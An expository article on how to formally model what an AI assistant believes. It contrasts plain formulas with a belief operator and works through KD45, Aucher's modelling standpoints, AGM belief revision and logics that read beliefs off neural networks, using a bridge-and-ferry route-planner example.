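# Modelling what an AI system believes, with and without a belief operator

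## Two ways to write down a belief

Epistemic logic is the branch of philosophical logic that uses formal languages to study knowledge and belief. Some writers use that name only for the logic of knowledge and call the logic of belief doxastic logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) traces the modern subject to G. H. von Wright's work of 1951, and its standard interpretation to Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Economists, computer scientists and AI researchers have since adopted it because its tools apply to anything that acts on limited information, such as a card player or a process in a computer network.

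There are two notations for modelling what an AI system believes. One lists what the system takes to be true, in plain formulas. The other describes the system from outside, with a special symbol for "the system believes that". In simple cases they look so alike that people switch between them without noticing. But they differ in what they can express, and this causes problems as soon as a statement contains the word "not".

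### The bridge and the ferry

Take a route-planning assistant, a program that runs on a language model and tells drivers how to cross a river. Call it s. Two statements matter to it:

- p: the bridge is open
- q: the ferry is running

Each of the two statements is either true or false, so there are four ways things could be. Logicians call these possible worlds. The sign ¬ means "it is not the case that".

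| World | Bridge | Ferry | True there |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | open | running | p, q |
| w2 | open | not running | p, ¬q |
| w3 | closed | running | ¬p, q |
| w4 | closed | not running | ¬p, ¬q |

The model contains nothing else, so if the city opens a tunnel, no formula in p and q can describe it. Standard epistemic logic uses the same simplification. The modeller fixes the basic statements at the start, and the agent never comes across a new one.

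Suppose the assistant has received a traffic bulletin that lists the bridge as open, and has no information about the ferry. It rules out w3 and w4 but not w1 or w2. Its belief state, E, is the set of worlds it does not rule out, here {w1, w2}. The assistant believes whatever is true in every world in E. It therefore believes that the bridge is open, because p is true in both worlds, but has no belief about whether the ferry is running, because q is true in w1 and false in w2. Gaining beliefs makes E smaller. For example, if a second bulletin lists the ferry as running, the assistant also rules out w2, and only w1 remains.

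The plain notation records the belief about the bridge as

p

This is an internal formula, an entry in the list of things that s takes to be true. It contains no mention of s. Read on its own, it could just as well be the modeller's opinion of the bridge, or the truth about it. Only the heading over the list settles whose view it is. The other notation puts the owner into the formula:

B_s p

The formula B_s p reads "s believes that p", where B_s is the belief operator. It describes what the assistant believes, not the state of the bridge, so it stays true if the bridge closes at noon and nobody tells the assistant.

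The two notations also differ in how they show that the assistant has no view about the ferry. The plain list shows this only by containing neither q nor ¬q. With the operator, we can write it as a formula, ¬B_s q ∧ ¬B_s ¬q, where ∧ means "and". *An Internal Version of Epistemic Logic* (Aucher, 2010) uses the same form for a man who cannot tell whether a coin in a closed box lies heads up.

### Three places for "not"

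Compare three formulas:

- ¬p: the bridge is not open.
- ¬B_s p: s does not believe that the bridge is open.
- B_s ¬p: s believes that the bridge is not open.

The formula ¬p is about the bridge, and its truth does not depend on the assistant. B_s ¬p and ¬B_s p are about the assistant, and people often confuse them. Adler (2000), in *Belief and Negation*, treats the confusion as a fallacy in its own right. If s believes that the bridge is closed, then s does not believe that it is open (as long as its beliefs are consistent). The reverse does not follow, because s may have no view. In the traditional vocabulary, B_s p and B_s ¬p are contraries, which means they cannot both be true but can both be false. The contradictory of B_s p is ¬B_s p, which is true exactly when B_s p is false.

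Four worlds allow fifteen non-empty belief states. The assistant believes p in three of them, {w1}, {w2} and {w1, w2}, believes ¬p in another three, and has no view on the bridge in the remaining nine. So ¬B_s p is true in twelve belief states, and B_s ¬p in only three. A reader who takes "does not believe it is open" to mean "believes it is closed" overlooks the nine states in which the assistant has no view.

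Adler blames the mistake partly on a misuse of the law of excluded middle, the principle that either p or ¬p is true. The bridge is either open or not, but it does not follow that everyone either believes it is open or believes it is not open. In his classroom example, students deny believing that the number of atoms in a table is odd and also deny believing that it is even, and they are consistent in doing so. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) makes the same distinction in symbols for knowledge. In the running example, the assistant believes "q or ¬q", since that holds in every world, but "s believes q, or s believes ¬q" is false.

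English also makes it easy to confuse lacking a belief with believing the opposite. "I don't think the ferry is running" normally means that the speaker thinks it is not running. Linguists call this neg-raising, and on one common explanation the hearer assumes that the speaker has an opinion one way or the other. That assumption is usually fair for a person standing on the quay, but we have no grounds for making it about a route planner that has never received a ferry timetable.

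Evidence can also give someone a reason to drop a belief without giving them a reason to believe its negation. Adler imagines a novice who test-drives a car, judges that it handles poorly, and then learns that he is not competent to judge. He now has a reason to stop believing that it handles poorly, but no reason to believe that it handles well. Likewise, if the assistant's bulletin turns out to be two days old, w3 and w4 return to E while w1 and w2 stay, so the model should change from B_s p to ¬B_s p. If a programmer instead adds ¬p to the list of facts, the assistant will believe without evidence that the bridge is closed.

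In the plain language, only ¬p is available. Someone can put ¬p on the list, which corresponds to B_s ¬p, or leave p off it. But leaving p off produces no formula, so there is nothing to negate, join to other formulas or use as a premise.

### What the operator means

The set E is enough to describe what one assistant believes in one situation. The general definition lets the belief state vary from world to world, because what a system believes is a fact about the world it is in. For example, the assistant would believe fewer things in a world where the bulletin never arrived.

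A model therefore has three parts: a set of worlds, a record of which basic statements are true in each, and an accessibility relation R_s. To write w R_s v is to say that in world w the system s considers world v possible. The operator then has this truth condition, with φ standing for any formula:

B_s φ is true in w if and only if φ is true in every world v such that w R_s v.

Hintikka's idea, in *Semantics for Propositional Attitudes* (1969), was that attributing an attitude to someone means dividing the possible worlds into those that accord with the attitude and those that do not.

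Now suppose the bulletin is wrong. The bridge closed at dawn and the ferry is running, so the real world is w3. The worlds accessible from w3 are still w1 and w2, because the assistant has not ruled them out. Whether B_s p is true at w3 depends only on w1 and w2. The bridge is open in both, so B_s p is true. B_s q is false because q is false at w2, and B_s ¬q is false because q is true at w1.

The definition requires the formula to be true in every accessible world. If it required only some accessible world in which the formula is true, the assistant would believe both that the ferry is running (because of w1) and that it is not (because of w2). That weaker condition means "s considers it possible that q", written ¬B_s ¬q. A stricter definition, under which E must contain all the p-worlds and nothing else, also fails. It gives the right answer for E = {w1, w2}, but once the assistant learns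 that the ferry is running, E shrinks to {w1}, and the strict definition would imply that the assistant no longer believes that the bridge is open.

The definition does not depend on how the system stores its information. It treats the system as a black box that sorts worlds into two sets. This is convenient for modelling a neural network, but it does not show where in the network to look for that information.

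### The KD45 axioms

The truth condition does not restrict the accessibility relation, and each restriction we add makes another principle of belief valid. The usual logic for belief is KD45, named after its axioms K, D, 4 and 5. In these axioms, → means "if … then" and ψ is a second arbitrary formula.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words | Restriction on R_s |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | B_s(φ → ψ) → (B_s φ → B_s ψ) | If s believes that φ implies ψ, and believes φ, it believes ψ | none |
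| D | B_s φ → ¬B_s ¬φ | s never believes both a formula and its negation | serial: from every world, at least one world is accessible |
| 4 | B_s φ → B_s B_s φ | If s believes φ, it believes that it believes φ | transitive: what two steps reach, one step reaches |
| 5 | ¬B_s φ → B_s ¬B_s φ | If s does not believe φ, it believes that it does not | Euclidean: worlds accessible from the same world are accessible from one another |

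The logic also has two rules. From φ and φ → ψ one may infer ψ, and whatever the logic proves, s believes.

Axiom K and the rule that s believes every theorem together give closure, the assumption that a reasoner believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Suppose the assistant learns that the ferry never runs while the bridge is open, that is, p → ¬q. This eliminates w1 and leaves E = {w2}. The assistant now counts as believing that the ferry is not running, whether or not any part of the program has drawn that conclusion. Hector-Neri Castañeda objected soon after Hintikka's book appeared that most people do not even understand all the consequences of what they know. Aucher grants the point for human-like agents but not for artificial ones, since a machine that reasons in a decidable logic will reach every consequence, given time. That is a good answer for a machine programmed to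 reason in the logic, but a language model learns its habits of inference from text, so for it closure is an idealisation that needs checking.

Axioms 4 and 5 concern the system's view of its own beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls axiom 5 quite controversial and places Hintikka himself nearer to KD4, which lacks it, although many later authors use KD45. Anyone who describes a system by a single set E has already accepted both axioms. E is the set of worlds accessible from the real world. If v is any world in E, then every world accessible from v is in E, by transitivity, and every world in E is accessible from v, by the Euclidean property. The worlds accessible from v are therefore exactly those in E, so the assistant's beliefs about its own beliefs must be right. This simplifies the mathematics, but whether a real assistant describes its own state so reliably is an empirical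 question, which representing its beliefs by a set containing w1 and w2 does not settle.

### Belief without truth

One familiar principle is missing from the table. The truth axiom, usually labelled T, is

B_s φ → φ

or "if s believes φ, then φ". Almost everyone accepts the corresponding principle for knowledge, since nobody can know that the bridge is open when it is closed. For belief it fails, and the running example shows how. In w3 the formula B_s p is true and p is false. The real world lies outside the assistant's belief state, and KD45 allows that.

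The operator becomes one for knowledge if every world must be accessible from itself. Then w3 would have to be among the worlds the assistant considers possible, p would no longer be true in all of them, and the assistant would not count as knowing that the bridge is open. Adding T to KD45 in this way produces S5, the logic that many computer scientists use for knowledge. Hintikka treated the failure of T as the defining difference between belief and knowledge. Without T, the assistant's beliefs may be wrong, but axiom D still requires them to be consistent. This usual reading of T assumes an observer who can compare E with the actual bridge, and this observer's standpoint is one of three that Aucher distinguishes.

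### Inside the assistant

The assistant has no component labelled E. It runs on a language model, which is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The network turns its input into long lists of numbers and transforms them through a series of layers. The numbers it computes for a particular input are its activations. They change with the input, unlike the weights, which are the numbers fixed by training. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from the activations. They might feed the model many statements whose truth they know, record the activations at one layer, and fit a classifier that separates the true statements from the false ones. Applied to "the bridge is open", the probe returns a score. Going from that score to B_s p is an interpretation that has to be defended. A probe with only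 two outputs, "true" and "false", also cannot register that the assistant has no view.

### Choosing a notation

Anyone who builds or checks such a model has to choose a notation. An engineer who maintains the assistant's working list of facts will probably want plain formulas, because they are short, ordinary logic applies to them, and the planner can act on p directly. Someone who has to report on the assistant needs an operator, though not necessarily all of KD45. MEL, the minimal epistemic logic of Banerjee and Dubois, does without nested operators such as B_s B_s p. An operator can also express sentences that s could never accept. The best known is the Moore sentence p ∧ ¬B_s p, which can be true. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) confirms that s cannot believe it in KD45.

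Suppose an investigator wants to know why the assistant sent a lorry to a bridge, and finds that the bridge was closed but the assistant believed it was open. If p means "the bridge is open", the finding is written ¬p ∧ B_s p. Without the operator, it becomes ¬p ∧ p, which is a contradiction.

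## Deciding whose standpoint the model takes

The investigator who wrote ¬p ∧ B_s p knew that the bridge was closed and that the assistant believed it was open. The assistant could not have written that formula, because it took p to be true. A technician who had the assistant's logs but no report on the bridge itself could have written B_s p but not ¬p. The three would model the same situation differently, so a modeller has to decide whose standpoint the model takes before choosing a notation.

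Aucher observed in 2010 that writers on epistemic logic seldom say whose standpoint a model takes, and compared the choice of standpoint to the choice of a frame of reference in physics. A ball dropped from the mast of a moving ship falls in a straight line relative to the ship and along a parabola relative to the harbour. Both descriptions are correct, but checking either one requires knowing its frame of reference.

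### The coin in the box

Aucher's main example has two people, Yann and Alice, in a room with a coin in a closed box. Alice opens the box and sees that the coin is heads up. Yann suspects nothing, and Alice knows this. An observer who has followed all this builds a model in which Alice knows which way up the coin is, but in Yann's model she doesn't know.

Let h stand for "the coin lies heads up". The observer needs three worlds:

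- a, the real world: heads up, and Alice has looked.
- b: heads up, and nobody has looked.
- c: tails up, and nobody has looked.

In world a, Alice considers only a possible, while Yann considers b and c possible but not a. In b and c, neither of them can tell b from c. Worlds a and b agree about the coin and differ only in what Alice believes, so the observer cannot merge them. At a, B_Alice h is true, and so is B_Yann(¬B_Alice h ∧ ¬B_Alice ¬h), which means Yann believes Alice has no view about the coin.

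Yann's model contains worlds b and c but not a, because it has not occurred to him that Alice might have looked. In his model, ¬B_Alice h is true. Alice's model contains all three worlds and is identical to the observer's, because she correctly perceived everything that happened.

The observer can extract Yann's model from her own by keeping the worlds he considers possible and any worlds accessible from those. Yann cannot recover the observer's model from his own, because a is not accessible from b or c. Rebuilding her model would require Yann's model, Alice's model and the fact that the coin lies heads up.

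### Two questions and an object of study

Aucher derives the possible standpoints from two yes-or-no questions. Is the modeller one of the agents whose beliefs the model describes? If not, does the modeller know the situation perfectly?

| Standpoint | Is the modeller one of the agents? | Does the modeller know the situation perfectly? | In the bridge example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | yes | not asked; the model may be wrong | the assistant |
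| Perfect external | no | yes | the investigator who knows about both the bridge and the belief |
| Imperfect external | no | no | the technician with only the logs |

*Perspectives on Belief and Change* (Aucher, 2008) illustrates the contrast with a poker game. A player models the game differently from a dealer who knows every hand. A spectator who sees only the bets would be an imperfect external modeller.

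The standpoint affects what goes into the model. An internal modeller has to include herself because the other agents have beliefs about her. For example, Yann's model covers what Alice believes about Yann's beliefs. An external modeller leaves herself out of the model. From the perfect external standpoint, which Aucher calls a kind of "divine" point of view, the same things are true in the model and in reality. An imperfect external modeller has to learn about the agents by watching them or asking them questions, and may be wrong. Aucher represents this modeller's view as a finite set of perfect external models, one for each situation she considers possible.

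The modeller also has to choose what the model describes, called the object of study. This is usually the actual state of the world together with the agents' beliefs about each other, but it could be the beliefs of a single agent. Aucher recommends stating both choices at the start, since each combination leads to its own kind of formalism. In the bridge example, the technician's ignorance of the river matters if the object is the bridge and the assistant's beliefs, but not if it is the assistant's beliefs alone.

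### Where familiar theories stand

Standard epistemic logic takes the perfect external standpoint. Evaluating B_s p at w3 in the previous section required a modeller who could identify w3 as the real world. AGM belief revision, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson's theory of how an agent should change its beliefs when it receives new information, takes the internal standpoint and models one agent. Its possible worlds represent how that agent sees its surroundings, and they include no other agents. Aucher classes an early version of Banerjee and Dubois's MEL as imperfect external, also with one agent. That fits the logic's stated purpose, which is to let one agent reason about what is known of another's beliefs (Banerjee and Dubois, 2014, *A simple logic for reasoning about incomplete knowledge*).

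Aucher objects that several theories meant for building artificial agents take the perfect external standpoint, which he considers at odds with the aim of implementing them in machines. A model built from that standpoint marks which world is the real one, and a robot cannot consult such a model. His examples are Cohen and Levesque's theory of intention, Rao and Georgeff's belief-desire-intention architecture, and the KARO and LORA frameworks.

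The complaint is right about formulas that a programmer loads into the machine to represent its surroundings. It has less force if the designer uses the theory as a specification, to describe from outside how the machine should behave when its beliefs are true and when they are false. Researchers in automated planning have also done much to fill the gap. *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems* adapts the standard models to the internal view of an agent in the situation. *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* (2019) lists several later constructions, including one that defines the rest of the model from the agent's belief state.

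### Placing the AI cases

Aucher writes about people and robots, not about neural networks, so the placements below are applications of his scheme and not claims of his.

**A researcher who reads activations** is an imperfect external modeller. The researcher can inspect every number in the network but still has to infer from those numbers what the network believes, and so does not have the divine view.

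**A test designer who fixed the facts but cannot see the beliefs** is also an imperfect external modeller if the beliefs are part of what is being studied. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) shows how easily two standpoints get mixed. The researchers used short stories, including one in which a barista named Noor believes her milk pitcher contains oat milk when it actually contains almond milk. They labelled each statement about the milk twice, once from Noor's perspective and once from that of an "oracle" who knows the facts. The researchers are perfect external modellers of Noor, who is fictional and has exactly the beliefs the story gives her, but not of the language model that processes the story, because writing the story did not settle what the network represents.

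**A network's own record of the world** is an internal model. If the assistant plans its routes from a list of formulas that contains p, then p counts as a fact in that model. If an engineer reconstructs the list from activations, its formulas still express the assistant's standpoint, but the engineer's confidence that the list is right belongs to a separate, imperfect external model.

A network that tracks a user's beliefs normally takes an internal standpoint too, because the user is interacting with it and has beliefs about it. Suppose the assistant, s, has learned that the bridge is closed, while a driver, u, still thinks it is open. In *Seeing is Believing*, Bolander gives the general form for ascribing a false belief to someone else. With p for "the bridge is open", that form becomes B_s ¬p ∧ B_s B_u p, which describes the assistant from outside. The assistant's own version is ¬p ∧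 B_u p, with no operator for s. A complete internal model would also include the driver's beliefs about the assistant, such as B_u B_s p, which matters if the driver takes the assistant's silence as confirmation that the bridge is open. Lorini and Romero (2019), in *Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases*, have a comparable case in mind, in which a human and a robot each have beliefs about the other's beliefs. When the network processes a story about Noor, its standpoint towards her is external, because she has no beliefs about the network.

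### Are there only three?

Aucher's three standpoints leave out a participant who knows the situation perfectly. He claims that the three are the only logically possible ones, because he reached them by successive yes-or-no divisions. But two yes-or-no questions can have four combinations of answers, and he asks about perfect knowledge only when the modeller is an outsider. A reviewer of his paper calls his internal standpoint "imperfect internal", which suggests a perfect counterpart. Alice has this perfect internal standpoint, since her model is identical to the observer's.

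This does not refute the classification. The definition of the internal standpoint allows for error but does not require it, so Alice falls under it, although Aucher's summary chart marks internal modellers as uncertain. A fourth standpoint would not help anyone who builds an agent, because Yann is as convinced as Alice that he has missed nothing, and only an outsider can tell which of them is right.

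A bigger problem with asking whether the modeller is one of the agents is that a modeller can take part in a situation without the other agents knowing it exists. Aucher describes an internal modeller as someone whom the other agents interact with and take into account, and an external one as someone who does not exist for them. Suppose the assistant runs silently in a car and reroutes the driver, who does not know it is there. The assistant takes part in the situation, but the driver has no beliefs about it. Aucher's internal models cannot represent this, because in them every agent has beliefs in every world, including the worlds that the driver considers possible. *Subjective Knowledge and Reasoning about Agents in Multi-Agent Systems* (Singh and Khemani, 2020) relaxes that requirement. In its models, an agent with no accessible worlds at a given world counts as absent there, so one agent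 can be unaware that another exists, and someone reading the model from outside can see the mistake. The three standpoints can still accommodate the silent assistant, but only if an agent can be part of the situation without being known to the others.

### Rebuilding the internal standpoint from outside

Aucher concedes that the internal standpoint is in a sense reducible to the perfect external one, if the modeller picks a suitable object of study. If the only object is the assistant's beliefs, a perfect observer writes down E = {w1, w2} and nothing about the real bridge. The assistant, modelling the river for itself, also has w1 and w2, so the two models coincide.

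He keeps the distinction anyway, because the matching object of study can become convoluted with several agents. He adds that the difference, though formally small, makes it easier to model how an agent in a group revises its beliefs. Keeping the distinction also makes practical sense for AI systems, because the reduction assumes an observer who knows E perfectly, while a researcher with a probe has at best a few candidates for E.

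### When a model changes standpoint midway

Suppose the researcher concludes from the activations that the assistant has a definite view about whether the bridge is open, but cannot tell which view. The candidates for E are {w1, w2}, where the assistant believes that the bridge is open, and {w3, w4}, where it believes that the bridge is closed. In both cases, B_s p ∨ B_s ¬p is true (∨ means "or"). If the researcher pools the worlds into a single set, {w1, w2, w3, w4}, the model wrongly attributes the researcher's uncertainty to the assistant, because that set is the belief state of an assistant with no view about the bridge. It makes ¬B_s p ∧ ¬B_s ¬p true.

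Aucher's 2008 thesis examines a published case of the same kind of slip. Herzig, Lang and Marquis began a 2004 paper with models that mark one world as actual, which is the perfect external standpoint. They then introduced events such as sending an email without knowing whether it will arrive. Such an event, which they called nondeterministic, turned the actual world into a set of "potential actual worlds". Aucher objects that this set has no clear meaning from the perfect external standpoint. The email example shows what the modeller does not know, not a property of the event. If the paper had taken the imperfect external standpoint from the start, the set would have contained the worlds that the modeller thought might be actual. Aucher's diagnosis fits the email example, but it would not fit a device that picks its outcome truly at random.

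A modeller can also make the opposite mistake and put an outsider's knowledge into the agent's model. In an example from *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017), an all-knowing observer can verify that a present is at PO2, but the father who has to plan how to get it cannot. A plan that sends him straight there because the present is there uses information he does not have. Similarly, an investigator who knows that the bridge is closed may add ¬p to the assistant's list and then wrongly predict that the assistant will avoid the bridge.

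A modeller can legitimately change standpoint if she does it as an explicit step. *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* (2017) defines a "perspective shift" for this. To find out whether Bob will be able to take a key from under the doormat, Anne moves from her own view of the situation to his, which has two candidate worlds, and works out what holds in both. Aucher describes how an internal modeller can "step back" by deleting her own accessibility relation, which leaves her with an imperfect external model of the others.

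A reader cannot detect an unannounced change of standpoint from the notation alone. Bolander, in *Epistemic planning*, uses models with several designated worlds for the internal perspective, while Aucher uses the same structure for the imperfect external one. Likewise, ¬p ∧ B_u p could express the standpoint of the assistant or of an observer on the riverbank. The reader should therefore ask who is unable to choose between the alternatives in a model, and how the agent could have come by any plain fact in an internal model. It helps if the modeller has declared a standpoint to check against. In *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning*, Aucher and Bolander say that they take the perfect external standpoint for ease of presentation, and they name the models to substitute for readers who prefer another.

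## Writing what a network takes to be true without an operator

Anyone can read formulas such as p directly from a database of a program's beliefs. A neural network stores only numbers, so listing what it takes to be true requires a rule for turning those numbers into formulas. Logicians have developed two kinds of rule, one based on how activity spreads through a network and one based on the states in which the network settles. AGM, the theory of belief revision that takes the agent's internal standpoint, describes how the resulting list should change when new information arrives.

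### Belief sets and belief bases

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set, a set K of plain formulas that contains all its logical consequences. In symbols, K = Cn(K), where Cn(K) is the set of those consequences. This is the closure assumption again, and it makes K infinite. If K contains p, it also contains p ∨ q, p ∨ ¬q and so on. For the bridge and the ferry, a belief set carries the same information as a belief state E. For example, the formulas true in every world in {w1, w2} are exactly the consequences of p.

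No program can store an infinite set, so in practice it works with a belief base, a finite list from which the other beliefs follow. Two bases can have the same consequences and still change differently when the assistant learns something new. For example, {p, ¬q} and {p, p → ¬q} both give E = {w2}, where the bridge is open and the ferry is not running. If the assistant then learns that the bridge is closed, it has to give up p. With the base {p, ¬q}, it keeps ¬q, which is listed separately, so E becomes {w4}. With the base {p, p → ¬q}, it believed ¬q only because it believed p, so it gives up ¬q too, and E becomes {w3, w4}. It might then still send a driver to ask about the ferry. A modeller who records only E cannot predict which of these two changes will happen.

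In AGM, K * φ is the belief set that results from revising K by φ. AGM sets conditions that any acceptable revision must meet, and more than one revision may meet them. For instance, K * ¬p must contain ¬p and be consistent. The star belongs to the language of the theorist, who describes the agent from outside, and not to the agent's own language. K * ¬p names a whole belief set, so it cannot be an entry in K. The assistant's list can contain "the bridge is open", but it has no formula for "if I learned that the bridge was closed, I would still believe that the ferry was not running".

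### Conditionals from spreading activity

Peter Gärdenfors, the G in AGM, also helped to start the logical work on networks. *Nonmonotonic inferences in neural networks* (Balkenius and Gärdenfors, 1991) defined an inference relation between a network's input and its output, and showed that it satisfies some basic postulates of nonmonotonic logic, in which adding a premise can remove a conclusion. In 2001 Hannes Leitgeb turned the idea into an exact result, and *What Do Hebbian Learners Learn?*, by Schultz Kisby, Blanco and Moss, later built on that result.

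This research maps a formula to a state of the network, that is, to a set of active neurons. It therefore does not need to find one neuron for each concept. In the simplest case the neurons are either on or off and the connections form no loops. Prop(S) is the set of neurons that are on once the activity in S has spread as far as it can, and it always includes S itself. Writing φ for the set of neurons that φ stands for, the conditional has this definition:

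φ ⇒ ψ holds in the network if and only if Prop(φ) contains every neuron in ψ.

Suppose the assistant includes a small network of three units. The sign unit comes on when a roadside sign reads "open" (r), and the notice unit comes on when the city has published a closure notice (n). The modeller interprets the third unit, the bridge unit, as p. It receives input from the sign unit with weight +1 and from the notice unit with weight −2, and comes on if its total input reaches 0.5.

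| Units switched on | Total input to the bridge unit | Units on at the end |
|---|---|---|
| sign | 1 | sign, bridge |
| notice | −2 | notice |
| sign and notice | 1 − 2 = −1 | sign, notice |

With the sign alone, the input is 1, which exceeds the threshold, so r ⇒ p holds and the list of what the network takes to be true is r, p. With both inputs, the total is −1, which is below the threshold, so (r ∧ n) ⇒ p fails and the list is r, n. The ordinary "if … then" rules out this combination, because r → p implies (r ∧ n) → p.

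Leitgeb's own networks, which he called inhibition nets, have no weights, and their inhibitory connections block other connections rather than neurons. He proved that they spread activity in the same ways as loop-free on-off networks with weights. He also proved that the laws governing ⇒ in such networks are exactly those of an existing nonmonotonic logic, the loop-cumulative logic of Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor. One of its laws is that adding to the input something that already follows from it doesn't change the result. In the example, switching on the sign and bridge units together gives the same result as switching on the sign unit alone.

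### Silence and denial

The bridge unit is off when the sign and the notice are both on, just as it is when there is no input. An inactive unit therefore shows only that the assistant does not take p to be true, which is compatible with its having no view on p. To represent p as false, the assistant needs a second unit for "the bridge is closed", which the notice could switch on. In a larger network the two bridge units might both come on, so the modeller has to check for the consistency that KD45 guarantees.

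*The Logic of Hebbian Learning* (Kisby, Blanco and Moss, 2022) has a symbol ¬, but it does not solve this problem. The formula ¬φ stands for all the neurons outside φ, and a conjunction stands for the neurons of both its parts together. In the three-unit network, ¬p stands for the sign and notice units, so (r ∧ n) ⇒ ¬p holds simply because the two inputs stay on. But n ⇒ ¬p fails, even though the notice is the only evidence against p.

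The paper's main example involves the same difficulty. A small network classifies both birds in general and penguins as flying. After training on an orca, a zebra and a panda, which share the penguin's colouring, it still classifies birds as flying, but not penguins. Kisby and colleagues describe this as learning that penguins do not fly. Their formulas show only that "penguin ⇒ flies" no longer holds, which leaves open whether the network takes penguins to be flightless. Even with their negation, "penguin ⇒ ¬flies" does not hold, because a penguin does not switch on the input units for the other animals.

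### Which of these languages contain operators

None of these languages has the belief operator B_s, but the Hebbian logics have other modal operators. These logics are named after Hebb's rule, which strengthens the connection between two neurons that are active together.

| Symbol | Intended reading | What it describes in the network |
|---|---|---|
| φ ⇒ ψ | typically, if φ then ψ | activity starting from φ reaches ψ |
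| Tφ | typically φ | where activity starting from φ ends up |
| Kφ | the agent knows φ | which neurons the connections lead to, whatever their weights |
| [φ+]ψ | ψ holds after one Hebbian update on φ | the network after one round of strengthening |
| [φ]ψ | ψ holds after learning φ | the network after strengthening until repetition has no further effect |

The 2022 logic has ⇒, T and [φ+]. Schultz Kisby and colleagues use K, T and [φ], and define ⇒ from T. They also reverse the convention for sets, so that a conjunction stands for the neurons its parts have in common. The two papers' treatments of T match only if the reader replaces every set with its complement.

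T does not mean "the network believes". Both logics accept Tφ → φ, which would be the truth axiom if T meant belief, and would make the network infallible. Here it holds only because the input neurons stay on. Similarly, Kφ → φ holds because every neuron counts as reachable from itself, without anyone having compared the network with the actual bridge.

The learning operators express belief change within the language, whereas AGM leaves it outside. Suppose the three-unit network repeatedly receives the "open" sign as input with no closure notice, and each update adds 1 to the weight between active units. After one update, the weight from sign to bridge is 2. Sign and notice together then give 2 − 2 = 0, which is too little to turn on the bridge unit. After two updates they give 3 − 2 = 1, and the bridge unit comes on. The assistant has learned to disregard closure notices, even though its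 training inputs included none. So (r ∧ n) ⇒ p was false at the start, but [r+][r+]((r ∧ n) ⇒ p) is true.

Schultz Kisby and colleagues prove that every formula with the operator [φ] has an equivalent without it. The network's connections and the way activity spreads before learning therefore alone determine what it will conclude after this kind of learning. They checked the main proofs with a computer proof assistant, but they leave open a complete set of laws for K and T together, which is needed for a complete set for the whole logic. Their networks are also far simpler than a language model, with neurons that are only on or off, and the theorem does not cover backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks.

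### Beliefs from stable states

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2022), in *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation*, start from the states in which a network settles. d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, restate the method and call its result the beliefs of the network. It has four steps:

1. Choose a logical language and its interpretations. An interpretation settles which basic statements are true, so for p and q the interpretations are w1 to w4.
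2. Choose an encoding map i. For each state x of the network, i(x) is the set of interpretations that fit x. Hidden units, which have no assigned meaning, make no difference to i(x).
3. Find X_inf, the set of states that the network approaches in the long run. These may be fixed points or states that keep recurring in a cycle.
4. Choose an aggregation function Agg, usually union or intersection, that combines the sets i(x) for all x in X_inf into a single set, M_N.

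In symbols, M_N = Agg({i(x) : x ∈ X_inf}). If M_N is not empty, it plays the same role as the belief state E. Let L be a list of plain formulas and M_L the set of interpretations that make all of them true. The network is a neural model of L if M_N is non-empty and lies inside M_L, which means that the network believes every formula in L. It is a semantic encoding of L if, in addition, everything it believes follows from L. The usual way to prove that a network is a semantic encoding of L is to show that M_N = M_L.

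One of their examples has two neurons, which could stand for p and q. Each has a bias of 2 (a constant added to its input), a connection of −1 to itself and a connection of −1.5 to the other, and is on when its total input is at least 0. If both are off, each receives 2 and turns on. If both are on, each receives 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and turns off. If only one is on, both are on at the next step. The network therefore ends up alternating between (0,0) and (1,1), which correspond to w4 and w1 when 1 is read as true and 0 as false. With union as the aggregation function, M_N = {w1, w4}, so the network believes that the bridge is open if and only if the ferry is running. With intersection, M_N is empty and the network has no coherent beliefs.

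Odense and d'Avila Garcez compare the alternation to seeing a Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. Union treats the two views as alternatives that the network leaves open. But one could also say that the network is certain of w1 at one moment and of w4 at the next. M_N does not distinguish between these descriptions, because it leaves out the order of the states.

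Intersection suits a network whose states each cover only part of the subject. Suppose a network receives the number of a bridge on a river and reports whether that bridge is open. Each stable state then settles only whether one bridge is open, so only the interpretations that fit all of those states represent what the network takes to be true about all the river's bridges.

The map that takes 1 as true and 0 as false is an instance of what the two papers call neurons-as-atoms. It treats a unit that is off as making its proposition false, rather than as leaving the proposition open. With its inputs held fixed, the three-unit network has four stable states, one for each combination of sign and notice. The bridge unit is on only when the sign is on and the notice is off. The union of the four states gives the belief p ↔ (r ∧ ¬n), where ↔ means "if and only if". On this reading, the network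 believes that the bridge is closed whenever nobody has put up a sign. The state with sign and notice both on, taken alone, gives r, n and ¬p.

The general definition also permits a map on which an active unit means that its statement is true and an inactive unit means nothing. The state with sign and notice on then gives r and n but leaves p open. In terms of the bridge and the ferry, the belief state is {w1, w2, w3, w4} on this map and {w3, w4} on neurons-as-atoms. The weights give no reason to prefer one map over the other, so a modeller who uses neurons-as-atoms should first check that "off" means "false" for each unit.

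Trained networks rarely match a list exactly, so both papers also define measures of fidelity, which run from 0 to 1. If two independent output units give p a probability of 0.9 and q a probability of 0.4, the network's fidelity to the list {p, ¬q} on the probabilistic measure is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Designers can also set the weights so that the network encodes a given list. d'Avila Garcez and Odense warn that later training may erase that knowledge, so the list may no longer describe the network.

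### What the plain formulas leave out

With a list obtained in either way, we still cannot state that the network has no view about the ferry, or that it is wrong about the bridge. A third truth value, "unknown", would mark the missing view in the interpretations, but to state it as a formula we would still need a symbol meaning "it is unknown whether", which is itself an operator. To state either fact, an observer needs a language with an operator, such as MEL.

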